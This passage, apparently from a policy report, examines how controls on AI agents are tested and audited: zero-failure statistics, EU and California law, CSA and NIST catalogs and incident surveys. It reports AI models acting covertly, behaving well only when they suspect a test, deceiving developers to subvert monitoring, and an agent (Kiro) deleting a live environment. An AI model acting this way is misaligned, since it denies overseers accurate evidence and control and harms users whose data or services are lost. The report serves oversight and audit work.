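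It is also hard to be sure that test conditions match real ones. In one of Ladkin's examples, developers had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured assessors that their program had none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. Years of operation without jamming would not have revealed the problem.

Published results for AI models often lack the information needed to use the formula. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined reports of zero or near-zero results from developers. An OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks and allowed 30 attempts at each, while in a Gemini report a challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts. None of these counts can simply be used as *n*. If a developer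 reports only "0%", readers can't tell whether it ran five trials or five thousand, and after five independent trials with a 0% result, the upper bound is still 45%.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) adapts the statistics to AI systems. It calculates a running upper limit on the chance that a system will fail in a way testers haven't seen yet. Testers can stop once the limit is low enough. This is a sensible way to decide how long to test, but its simplest form assumes that each input comes independently from one fixed distribution. Several features of AI agents make that assumption doubtful.

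#### Attackers

An attacker chooses inputs deliberately. Suppose one customer message in a million would cause the agent to delete records in a way the monitor misses. Thousands of tests on ordinary messages would almost certainly find no failures. But an attacker who discovers the message can send it every day, and the monitor will fail close to 100% of the time on those attempts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* therefore distinguishes between observing no failures in tests and guaranteeing a failure rate.

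IEC 61508 mostly leaves preventing malicious actions to other standards. The new edition, like the draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, requires analysts to consider malicious actions when they identify hazards but sets no further requirements for preventing them. A high safety integrity level (SIL) is therefore weak evidence that a control would stop someone trying to defeat it.

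#### Updates and replacement models

Littlewood and Wright had to decide how much old evidence to keep after a single repair, but the company may replace the agent's whole model several times a year. Even if the monitor stayed the same, it would face different demands, because a new model may write longer scripts or find other ways to do the same job.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies statistical limits on the chance that an AI agent completes a multistep task. These limits could inform decisions about deploying dangerous agents, but the paper warns that they hold only under stated assumptions, including assumptions about how results carry over to a new setting. Audits do not test these assumptions, and changing them can change the result substantially.

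Comparing the old and new agents' overall failure rates may not be enough. *agent-risk* (2026), on assessing the risk of changes to AI agents, notes that errors at different points in a run can offset each other. A prediction can therefore match the total in a live comparison even when it is wrong about individual steps. In the company's case, a new agent might delete fewer records during address corrections and more during merges.

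The company can keep some of its test results after a model update. Results for the permissions should still apply, because the database rejects a forbidden command regardless of which model wrote it. Results for the written instruction depend almost entirely on the model, so the company could reasonably start that count again from zero. Results for the monitor depend on the model more than those for the permissions but less than those for the instruction.

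#### Agents that recognize a test

Unlike a relief valve, some AI models can tell a test from an emergency. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that this could bias test results in either direction. A model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

Experiments suggest that a model's awareness of being evaluated affects its behavior. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models, suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation. The model then acted covertly more often. When they introduced reasoning about being in an evaluation, it did so less often. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation would be.

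Other results are less clear. *SayDo* (2026) tested whether models act safely when they control robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its visible reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. But suspecting a test did not appear to influence outcomes systematically. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated evaluation, where the correct response might be to refuse, then poured the liquid anyway.

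Even if awareness caused the whole difference, the bias would depend on how often the model was aware. If it suspected a test in a fifth of the episodes, the measured rate would be 36% instead of 39%, which is a small error for most purposes. If it suspected a test in every episode, the measured rate would be 24%. A model that recognized every test and behaved perfectly in all of them could go through any number of tests without a recorded failure.

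More testing may not solve this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. If the model uses one strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, combining many kinds of test doesn't add up their information, because the same strategy determines all the results. The paper also proves that if harm is rare enough, no test of practical size can provide informative evidence of safety by finding no harm. For example, a model that causes harm once in a million runs would pass a thousand independent tests 99.9% of the time. A perfectly safe model would always pass, so passing does little to distinguish the two.

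Awareness of being tested also comes in several kinds. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models and concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind the researchers measured. A company that asks its agent whether it thinks it is being tested would learn about only one kind.

Among the seven measures, the problem is most serious for those whose success depends on the agent's choices. An agent that obeys the written instruction during tests might ignore it on the live system. It might also make only obvious deletions in a test, so that the monitor isn't tested on difficult ones. To test the monitor, engineers can instead write the harmful commands themselves and feed them in, so that the test doesn't depend on how the agent behaves.

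### Does adopting a control reduce harm?

Even if every part of a control tests well, people may not be safer once an organization adopts it. Surgeons have unusually good data on this because so many hospitals adopted the same measure, a one-page safety checklist from the World Health Organization. Before the anesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room, the team stops to confirm details such as the patient's identity, the surgical site and the sponge count.

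Haynes and colleagues reported the first large trial in 2009, in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*. They followed 3,733 patients at eight hospitals around the world before the hospitals introduced the checklist, and 3,955 afterward. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of serious complications fell from 11% to 7%.

Deaths fell by nearly half, a remarkable effect for such a simple measure. But the trial compared the same hospitals before and after they adopted it, with no separate group that continued without it. Some of the improvement could have come from the training, from other changes at the time, or from teams taking more care because researchers were watching.

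Urbach and colleagues studied a much larger adoption in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, published in 2014. The province had begun requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist, and they reported using it almost always. The researchers compared 109,341 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before adoption with 106,370 in the three months after. The adjusted death rate was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The complication rate hardly changed, going from 3.86% to 3.82%.

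The Ontario study was also a before-and-after comparison, so it shares some of the earlier trial's weaknesses despite its size. Its 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. The results are therefore compatible with a worthwhile benefit, but not with one close to what Haynes and colleagues found.

In an editorial published with the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that the checklist probably failed there because many teams weren't really using it. Getting a surgical team to stop and talk is much harder than ticking the boxes. Critics of the study also objected that three months is too short for such a change to take hold.

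Leape's explanation is plausible, but it needs independent evidence. If people infer from a poor result that nobody really used the checklist, no result could count against the checklist. Someone would have to watch operations, record how teams used the checklist and compare the outcomes.

The two studies also bear on different decisions. A hospital that plans to train its teams carefully may reasonably hope for some of the benefit in the 2009 trial. A health minister considering a reporting requirement should give more weight to the Ontario study, because Ontario adopted such a requirement. The same distinction applies to the company's human approval step. A study in which attentive employees refuse bad commands would show what the step can do, but not what happens after a manager orders every team to install it.

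### What safety audits miss

Hospitals in Ontario reported nearly perfect use of a checklist without a clear reduction in deaths. Drew Rae and David Provan offer a general explanation for such results in *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019). "Safety work" is what organizations do in the name of safety, such as audits, training sessions and risk assessments. The "safety of work" is whether people avoid injury while doing their jobs. Rae and Provan argue that organizations have their own reasons to do safety work, including reassuring themselves and satisfying outsiders, so it can continue whether or not it prevents injuries. A claim that it prevents injuries therefore needs evidence of that effect.

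The paper explains why useless safety work might continue. A site that stops holding a pointless weekly meeting will look less safe to its regulator, even if nobody's risk has changed. The paper is theoretical and has no sample of accidents or companies, so it doesn't show how much safety work is useless.

In *Audit masquerade* (2024), Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae analyzed 327 corrective actions from 71 safety audit reports. They found that most of the actions dealt with paperwork and the management system, and few dealt directly with hazards in the work itself. For example, a company might respond to an audit by updating a form or adding a missing signature while leaving a dangerous machine as it was.

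The study of 71 audits examined what auditors asked companies to fix, not how many accidents followed. Correcting a document can sometimes prevent harm. At Buncefield, for example, a reliable log of the sticking gauge would have been very useful. But the audits mostly produced changes to documents, which is a good reason to doubt that a completed audit demonstrates much about the controls.

An auditor of the company's approval step could easily make the same mistake. She could confirm that a written procedure exists, that the employee has signed it and that the software has logged a decision for every command. All of this would still be true if the employee approved every command without reading it.

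A better test is to plant harmful commands among the routine requests, on a copy of the database, and count how many the employee refuses. If she refuses 29 out of 29, the auditor can be 95% confident that she misses no more than about 10% of commands like these, provided the formula's assumptions hold. They may not hold for long, because an employee can learn to recognize a test too. The planted commands should therefore resemble the agent's real ones and arrive without warning, including late in the afternoon, after she has approved forty harmless requests.

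## How do AI laws and standards define controls on agents?

An auditor can test the company's approval step by planting harmful commands and counting how many the employee refuses. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 would not require this test, because their main duties don't cover an agent that tidies up customer records. Voluntary guidance and control catalogs do cover such agents, but mostly leave the choice of test to the company or its auditor.

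The wording also varies, with the EU rules and SB 53 mostly using "measures", "safeguards" or "mitigations" and the catalogs using "controls". For an auditor, the wording matters less than what a company must do (have the measure, be able to use it, or show that it has an effect) and who checks.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or help employers recruit. Suppose the company starts offering store credit and lets its agent decide who qualifies. The European Commission's *Article 14* would require the system's designers to build it so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use.

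The article calls its controls "oversight measures". The provider, which develops the system, either builds them in or identifies measures for the deployer, which uses the system. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

These requirements are mostly about what the overseer can do. Oversight must "aim to" prevent or minimize risks, which is close to "planned" in Sklet's definition. If an employee can refuse any credit decision but approves them all, that alone doesn't show that the provider broke the rule. The word "effectively" allows a stricter reading, since a regulator could argue that nobody can effectively oversee a system that sends them a request every ten seconds.

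The provider must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of this bias. At the company, a manager who sets an approval quota may affect the employee's judgment more than any warning in the provider's manual.

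The article is more specific about stopping a system and about biometric identification. The stop procedure must halt the system "in a safe state", so a switch that can interrupt a merge after the agent has removed the old records would presumably not qualify, however quickly it worked. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities. The second confirmation adds less protection than it appears to if both people look at the same blurred photograph.

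The Act requires the provider's technical documentation to demonstrate compliance. For human oversight, this means showing that people can oversee the system, which doesn't establish how many errors they catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses how to check that ability. For most high-risk uses, including credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system before selling it. National authorities enforce the rules afterward, except that the EU's AI Office oversees some systems, including those whose provider also made the underlying model.

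The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which amends the Act, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (Legal 500, 2026) notes that these dates are fixed regardless of when the delayed technical standards appear. Systems already on the market by the relevant date stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Companies will probably argue about whether replacing an agent's model is a significant change.

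The Omnibus also clarifies which AI systems are "safety components", a status that can make a system high-risk. A system qualifies if it has a safety function, which means that its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. It also qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board uses the same two criteria to define a safety critical element, and neither definition requires the component or element to work. This makes sense for a rule that assigns duties, because otherwise a manufacturer could avoid them by making a useless safety component.

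### A ban that depends on results

Since December 2, 2026, EU law has applied a stricter test to one group of safeguards. The Omnibus bans AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Even if the provider never intended such output, the ban applies if the output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" it. Violating the Act's prohibitions can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

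According to one of the regulation's recitals, which guide its interpretation, "adequate" safeguards must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output. They must also allow for foreseeable attempts to get around them. The recital's examples include output filters and abuse detection, but also "safe prompt design" and usage restrictions.

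Under the recital, a written instruction to a model can be a safeguard, as the function auditor would say, but the provider complies only if its safeguards demonstrably work, as the evidence auditor requires.

This test is easier to apply to images than to human oversight. An inspector can submit a prohibited request a hundred times and check the results, whereas an overseer's performance depends on her training, her workload and the time of day. The ban doesn't cover an agent that deletes records, but legislators could write a similar rule for agents, since an inspector can also try a forbidden command a hundred times on a copy of a database.

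### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The company's agent runs on another firm's model, and that firm may have its own duties. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control. They can comply by following a code of practice, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may also use other appropriate methods.

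The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) calls its controls "systemic risk mitigations". Signatories recognize that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, and that continuously assessing the effectiveness of their mitigations is important. This goes further than Article 14, because assessing effectiveness requires providers to look at results. But the safety chapter applies to providers of models and not to AI systems, so it doesn't cover the company's permissions, approval step and backups.

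Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework that outlines how it will ensure that the systemic risks from its models are "acceptable", according to the text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The signatory then has to implement the framework and keep it up to date.

Much of the checking begins inside the company that provides the model. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the AI Office told signatories at a July 2026 meeting that data on how people use a model after release can also be used to assess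 its risks.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the underlying duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, require corrective measures and issue fines. It sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. One set of requests covered model security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. If the answers are insufficient, the office can also evaluate a model itself.

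In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that the office has little power over the definitions it uses to enforce the rules. Providers decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose that these are decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

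A provider could retest a faulty safeguard until it passes. Disclosing its rule for when to stop testing would take very little effort and would let the AI Office see this.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they apply mitigations against catastrophic risks, review whether the mitigations are adequate before deploying a model, and use third parties to assess how effective they are.

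SB 53 doesn't list acceptable mitigations or set a minimum level of effectiveness. A developer with modest mitigations could comply by describing them accurately and applying them. The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with their own frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer therefore needs evidence mainly for the claims it chooses to make.

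Crane's complaint that AI companies advertise safety guards that "are not there" is about this kind of claim. But SB 53 wouldn't cover the loss of PocketOS's data, because a catastrophic risk under the law involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

The law does refer to "controls" when it defines the incidents that developers must report. One such incident is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behavior, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The developer normally has 15 days to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Under this definition, a control that a model has subverted still counts as a control.

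### Guidance written for agents

In an August 2026 report written at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues sort controls by when they act. A prevention control acts before a failure, either by changing a condition that makes the failure more likely or by interrupting the process that leads to it. A recovery control detects a failure already under way and limits its consequences. The government has not committed to any course of action as a result of the report.

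The written instruction, the permissions and the approval step are prevention controls for the hazard of unauthorized deletion. The monitor, the stop switch and the backups are mainly recovery controls, and the log is a foundational control that supports both kinds.

Reid and colleagues call checks on these controls "assurance activities". Examples include restoring the backups as a test and planting a harmful command for the employee to find.

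The report doesn't require any of the controls it lists. The deploying organization decides which to adopt and whether they manage the risk well enough. Reid and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the same failure may be trivial in one deployment and very serious in another. The drawback is that the organization that wants to deploy the agent also judges whether its controls are sufficient.

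The report is more definite about who can apply each control. The company can narrow its own agent's permissions, but not those of a supplier's agent that sends it address corrections. To control that agent, it may have to rely on a contract or the rules of a shared platform. An auditor who sees "supplier's agent has restricted permissions" on the company's list should therefore ask how the company would know that.

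Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which is also voluntary, focuses more on whether human approval works in practice. It recommends that deployers track how often reviewers override an agent and how long reviews take.

Both figures are useful but easy to misread. An override rate of 1% could mean that 1% of the agent's commands are harmful and the employee catches all of them, or that 4% are harmful and she catches a quarter. If the rate falls after a model update, the new model may be making fewer mistakes, or the employee may have started to trust it too much.

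Review times can show that a reviewer hasn't read a script, for example if she approves 200 lines in two seconds. A ten-minute review is much weaker evidence that she read it, because she may have been on the phone. The company also doesn't know how many harmful commands she has seen, but it would if it planted them itself.

### One control and its audit

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry nonprofit, publishes a catalog called the AI Controls Matrix. The current version has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, according to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026). A company earns Level 1 by completing a 320-question self-assessment and submitting the result to CSA's public registry. Level 2 requires a third-party audit.

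The catalog's entry on the limits of agents, AIS-11, reads in full: "Establish security boundaries for agents." It doesn't specify what the boundaries should keep the agent away from, or how strong they have to be. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), released in June, contains five steps for auditing it at a company that uses AI products, like the invented company:

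| What the auditor checks | What a good result would establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The acceptable use policy covers agents, and staff know about it | The company has told employees how they may use agents | Whether anything stops the agent from deleting records |
| Employees receive training before they use agents | They have had a chance to learn the risks | Whether the employee who approves commands can recognize a bad merge |
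| Someone approves each agent tool on the basis of a documented risk assessment | Somebody considered the risks beforehand | Whether the assessment was right, or covered merges at all |
| The company monitors its use of agents for violations and unexpected behavior | Monitoring takes place | What share of harmful commands it misses |
| The company requires vendors to document their agents' features and controls | Vendors have to describe their controls | Whether those controls work on the route the agent uses |

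An auditor could complete all five steps without checking the agent's database permissions. A company could therefore do well on all of them while its agent had access to a token as powerful as the one in the PocketOS incident.

Other entries partly fill the gap left by AIS-11. Under AIS-02, the auditor checks whether access policies give each user only the rights they need. Under AIS-09 and AIS-10, the auditor checks that the company regularly has people attack the filters on its AI system's inputs and outputs. A full audit would reveal much more than these five steps, but someone who reads only that the company "meets AIS-11" could easily assume that the agent's boundaries have passed a test.

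The same catalog's entry on sandboxing, AIS-13, is more demanding. A sandbox is an isolated environment in which software can run without affecting anything outside it. AIS-13 states that the sandbox's purpose is to prevent unintended interactions with critical systems or data. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), the auditor inventories the provider's components, selects a sample, examines how the provider has isolated them and reviews evidence from isolation tests. The auditor then evaluates how well the sandboxes withstand deliberate attacks.

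An auditor assessing AIS-13 still relies largely on tests that the provider ran, but at least knows what the control is for. AIS-11 would be much easier to test if it specified a hazard, as in "establish boundaries that prevent agents from deleting production data".

Bregkou also compares the matrix with other standards. Of its 247 entries, 50 have no gap against the EU AI Act, 112 have a partial gap and 85 have a full gap. The comparison can help a company avoid duplicating paperwork. It compares the topics the two documents cover, so a close match isn't evidence that the company's controls work.

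CSA is also extending the matrix to more severe risks with a Catastrophic Risk Annex, announced in May 2026. Security MEA's *CSAI Foundation Advances Efforts to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* describes the annex as covering loss of human oversight and uncontrolled system behavior. Human oversight is hard to audit from documents, so the annex will be more useful if its audit steps resemble those for AIS-13 rather than those for AIS-11.

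### NIST's three-part test

The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a large catalog of security and privacy controls, SP 800-53, and a companion guide to assessing them, SP 800-53A (2022). The guide contains the clearest test in any of these documents. An assessor determines how far a control is:

1. implemented correctly,
2. operating as intended, and
3. producing the desired outcome with respect to the system's security and privacy requirements.

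The company's approval software could pass or fail each part separately. If the software covers only one of the agent's two connections to the database, the company hasn't implemented it correctly. If it covers both but crashes under a heavy load and lets commands through, it isn't operating as intended. If it holds every command on its list, but the list omits merges and the agent destroys records by merging them, the software passes the first two parts and fails the third.

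The third part can expose a faulty design, but its outcome depends on the requirements. If the company's only written requirement is that nobody may delete a table without approval, the software would pass all three parts even if the agent wiped out thousands of customer records by merging them. An assessor should therefore compare the requirements with the hazards before testing anything, which is also where Leveson and Thomas start.

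Assessors can examine documents and settings, interview people, and test the control. An examination may be enough to show that the company has installed the software on both connections, but the outcome is harder to establish without a test or good operating records. The guide lets organizations decide how deep an assessment should go, so a reader who sees that a control is "satisfied" still needs to know which methods the assessor used.

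NIST has also started to adapt its catalog, SP 800-53, to agents. In August 2025 it proposed a series of "overlays", which select controls from the catalog and adjust them for a particular kind of system. One proposed overlay is for single agents and another is for groups of agents. Since the overlays draw on the same catalog, assessors could apply the three-part test to them. Bregkou points out that NIST's better-known AI Risk Management Framework is a risk framework, not a catalog of controls.

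### The instruments side by side

| Instrument | Its term for controls | What it requires | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | Oversight measures | Capability, with documents that demonstrate it | Usually the provider, then public authorities |
| Omnibus ban on certain images (since December 2026) | Safety measures and other safeguards | Evidence of effect | The provider, then public authorities |
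| EU code, safety chapter | Systemic risk mitigations | Presence, with continuous assessment of effect | The provider, then the AI Office |
| SB 53 | Mitigations | An accurate public description, which the developer must follow | The developer, any third parties it uses, and the attorney general |
| Reid and colleagues | Prevention, recovery and foundational controls | Nothing; the listed controls could work in principle | The deployer |
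| Singapore's framework | Controls, including human approval | Figures on how reviewers behave | The deployer |
| AI Controls Matrix | Control objectives | Anything from documents to test results, depending on the entry | The company (Level 1) or a third party (Level 2) |
| NIST SP 800-53 and 53A | Controls | Presence, operation and outcome | Assessors whom the organization chooses |

### Why count a written policy?

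NIST and CSA treat a written policy as a control. The access control section of NIST's catalog begins with AC-01, "Policy and Procedures". Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* matches AC-01 to two entries in CSA's matrix. CSA's entries on auditing and application security also begin with policies. The EU code and SB 53 require a document too, but they call it a framework and distinguish it from the mitigations it describes. ICMM doesn't count policies as controls, because they don't directly prevent an accident.

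The catalogs have good reason to include policies, because most technical controls depend on decisions that someone has to keep making. A policy can settle who may change the database permissions, who has to agree and how often someone reviews them. Without one, an administrator who widens the agent's rights hasn't broken any rule. A policy also gives an auditor something to compare with what people actually do.

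Both organizations also try to prevent empty policies. NIST says that merely restating the controls does not count as a policy. CSA requires a company to write, apply and evaluate its policies, and to review them at least once a year. For the application security entry, the auditor also checks whether anyone collects and reviews the logs of access to the provider's systems.

This reasoning applies to people much better than to agents. Reid and colleagues note that deterrents such as dismissal and liability don't work on an agent. An administrator knows she may lose her job if she ignores the company's deletion policy. An agent faces no such penalty, so the effect of its written instruction depends on how reliably the model follows it. An auditor should therefore list the staff policy and the agent's instruction as separate controls and test them separately, even if the wording is identical.

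## What do incidents and outside assessments show about controls on AI agents?

A written policy is useful only while someone keeps it up to date, and AI developers' public documents often don't name that person. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) found this gap in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, where they applied three hazard analysis methods to a coding agent working inside a generic AI laboratory. They pieced the laboratory together from published safety frameworks, system cards, risk reports and laws. They assumed it had a reasonable set of controls, including activity monitoring, human review of code and restricted access, and asked what could still go wrong.

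### Owners, delays and drift

Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) checks whether the plan for a system assigns every responsibility and provides the feedback each decision needs. The public documents covered enforcement and monitoring fairly thoroughly but gave much less detail about who makes the decisions. For example, they named nobody responsible for maintaining access policies, reporting incidents, or pausing or restricting the AI. They also named nobody who could scale back an agent's deployment, although they did name someone who could expand it.

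The invented company would have a similar gap if nobody was responsible for the list of destructive commands in its approval software, and so nobody corrected the omission of merges.

Carlucci and colleagues don't conclude that real laboratories lack these owners, because a company can appoint one without announcing it. The gap is more surprising for catastrophic risk assessments and their quarterly summaries, because these correspond to legal duties and outsiders could reasonably expect to learn who carries them out.

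Carlucci and colleagues used STPA, the method that sorts unsafe control actions into four types, to examine the command that shuts down an agent. Staff might give the command only after the agent has produced something harmful, because the company's decision procedure takes too long or the alert sits in a queue. In either case, the shutdown command itself could work correctly.

A time limit makes this kind of control easier to check. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI states that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An auditor could test this by issuing unannounced halt orders and timing them. If 59 independent orders all took effect within 35 seconds, the auditor could be 95% confident that at most about 5% of orders under similar conditions would take longer.

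But the 35 seconds are counted from the order to halt. Suppose a monitor takes 30 minutes to flag a problem, a delay Carlucci and colleagues mention in their generic laboratory, and staff then take another ten to decide. The output would stop more than 40 minutes after the problem began, and a faster halt would barely change that. A specification for the whole response would have to count time from the agent's first harmful action.

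The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) looks for accidents that could develop out of ordinary variation in people's work, without any single failure. Carlucci and colleagues describe four ways this could happen:

- Several controls loosen together. Staff grant exceptions, remove alerts that have never caught anything and have less time for each review as the agent produces more code. Each decision may be sensible, but they all reduce protection.
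- A new model arrives overnight, while the monitor's settings still suit the old one.
- The agent writes more and more of the code and the tests, so its mistakes become part of what people and software treat as normal.
- The reviewer reads the agent's explanation together with its code and checks whether the code matches the explanation, instead of judging it independently.

The gradual loosening could make the company's permissions and human approval fail for the same reason. A manager under pressure to get more done might widen the permissions and shorten the reviews in the same month.

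Carlucci and colleagues describe how controls could drift, but they did not confirm that this happens. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, and they had only descriptions of how people are supposed to work. They used language models to suggest some of the candidate scenarios and acknowledge that other analysts might have found different ones. They also dropped two ideas, one because the assumed controls made it unrealistic and the other because it was an ordinary software quality problem. Finding out whether controls drift in practice would require operating records, such as the number and age of permission exceptions and the time from each alert to someone's response.

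### Two surveys of incidents

Incident reports describe actual harm, but they rarely include enough detail to establish the state of each control. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) collects 52 public incidents involving language models and AI agents, from March 2016 to January 2026, from news stories, research papers, security reports and incident databases. For each incident, it assesses whether a working "harness" would have prevented the harm. A harness is the software around a model, including permission checks, output filters and isolated environments.

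They judged that a harness would have fully prevented 40 of the incidents and partly mitigated 11. They attributed only one incident mainly to the model's own goals, which involved CICERO, Meta's AI that plays the board game Diplomacy.

The survey is reasonable evidence that better software around the model could have helped in most of these cases, but it doesn't show what had happened to the controls already there. An incident that a working harness would have prevented could involve a control that was absent, incapable or disabled. At Buncefield, for example, a working high-level switch would have prevented the overfill whether the site had never bought a switch, had bought an unsuitable one or had left its lever in the wrong position.

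There are other reasons for caution. The coders knew how each incident had ended, which can make prevention look easier than it would have been at the time. Ng and colleagues don't report in their main text how often independent coders agreed, and the results support the view they were arguing for. The collection also includes incidents as old as Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that drew criticism for what it wrote. Ng and colleagues rightly treat the survey as evidence of a recurring pattern and not as proof of what caused each incident.

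Their review of 12 agent systems is more direct evidence that agent systems often lack a check that refuses to accept work as finished without evidence such as passing tests. Documentation showed this check in only two, GitHub Copilot's coding agent and OSWorld, which is a benchmark rather than a product. Another four had a partial version. Eleven of the systems captured the output of the agent's tools, and nine captured its changes to files. Most therefore collected useful evidence but left users to examine it, much as the company does with its activity log.

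Ng and colleagues scored public documentation, so they would have missed a check that a vendor hadn't described. They also point out that such a check can reject a false claim that a task is complete but can't prevent a deletion during the task. Preventing a deletion requires a control that acts before it happens, such as a permission or an approval.

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, limited their survey to systems that plan and use tools over several steps. They screened 363 items and kept 62 incidents, of which 35 came from the AI Incident Database and 26 from companies' own accounts and researchers' disclosures. They assigned each incident a primary layer of control and, where appropriate, secondary layers:

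| Layer | Incidents with this primary layer | Incidents involving this layer at all |
|---|---|---|
| The individual agent, including its guardrails and permissions | 52 | 53 |
| Interactions among agents | 7 | 17 |
| Human supervision | 2 | 43 |
| Operations, including deployment, monitoring and rollback | 1 | 49 |

The coding rule produces much of the pattern in the middle column, so it would be a mistake to spend the whole safety budget on guardrails for individual agents based on that column alone. Coders assigned each incident to the earliest layer that could have stopped it if that layer had worked correctly. Suppose the company's agent has excessive permissions, an employee approves its bad command without reading it, and nobody can restore the records. Coders would list the individual agent as the primary layer even if an investigator considered the employee's approval the worst mistake.

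The last column is more informative, since it shows that the coders found more than one layer involved in 51 of the 62 incidents. Telukunta and colleagues had predicted that human supervision and interactions among agents would be the primary layer in a substantial share of incidents, but together the two were primary in only nine. They report that this prediction failed and base their argument on the secondary layers instead.

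Language models did the coding, and the first author settled disagreements. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.83 between two differently worded prompts to the same model, and 0.643 when a model from another company coded the same items. The lower figure is the better guide to reliability, because a single model tends to make the same mistakes under both prompts. The two companies' models disagreed mostly about whether a system was autonomous enough to include. Resolving those disagreements added about a fifth of the final incidents, so the survey's coverage depended heavily on the choice of coder.

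Telukunta and colleagues also scored 35 companies' agent deployments from public information, and all 35 fell into the lowest of five maturity bands, which covers scores below 0.25. A deployment's weakest layer counts for 60% of its total score, and the average of all four layers counts for 40%. Most deployments scored 0.25 on three layers and zero on the fourth, interactions among agents, so their average was 0.1875 and their total was 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.1875 = 0.075.

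This result depends heavily on the scorers' decision to count a control as absent if they found no public evidence of it. They describe the scores as lower bounds. Carlucci and colleagues classified similar gaps as unknown, which seems better for a company's internal controls, because companies have good reasons not to publish them. A low score is a reason to ask the company for evidence, but reporting it as a finding that the controls don't exist would be unfair.

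### The Kiro outage

Accounts differ on what caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, in December 2025. According to a Financial Times report, described in a Reuters story that The Standard carried, engineers had allowed Kiro, an AI coding agent, to change a system that customers used. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

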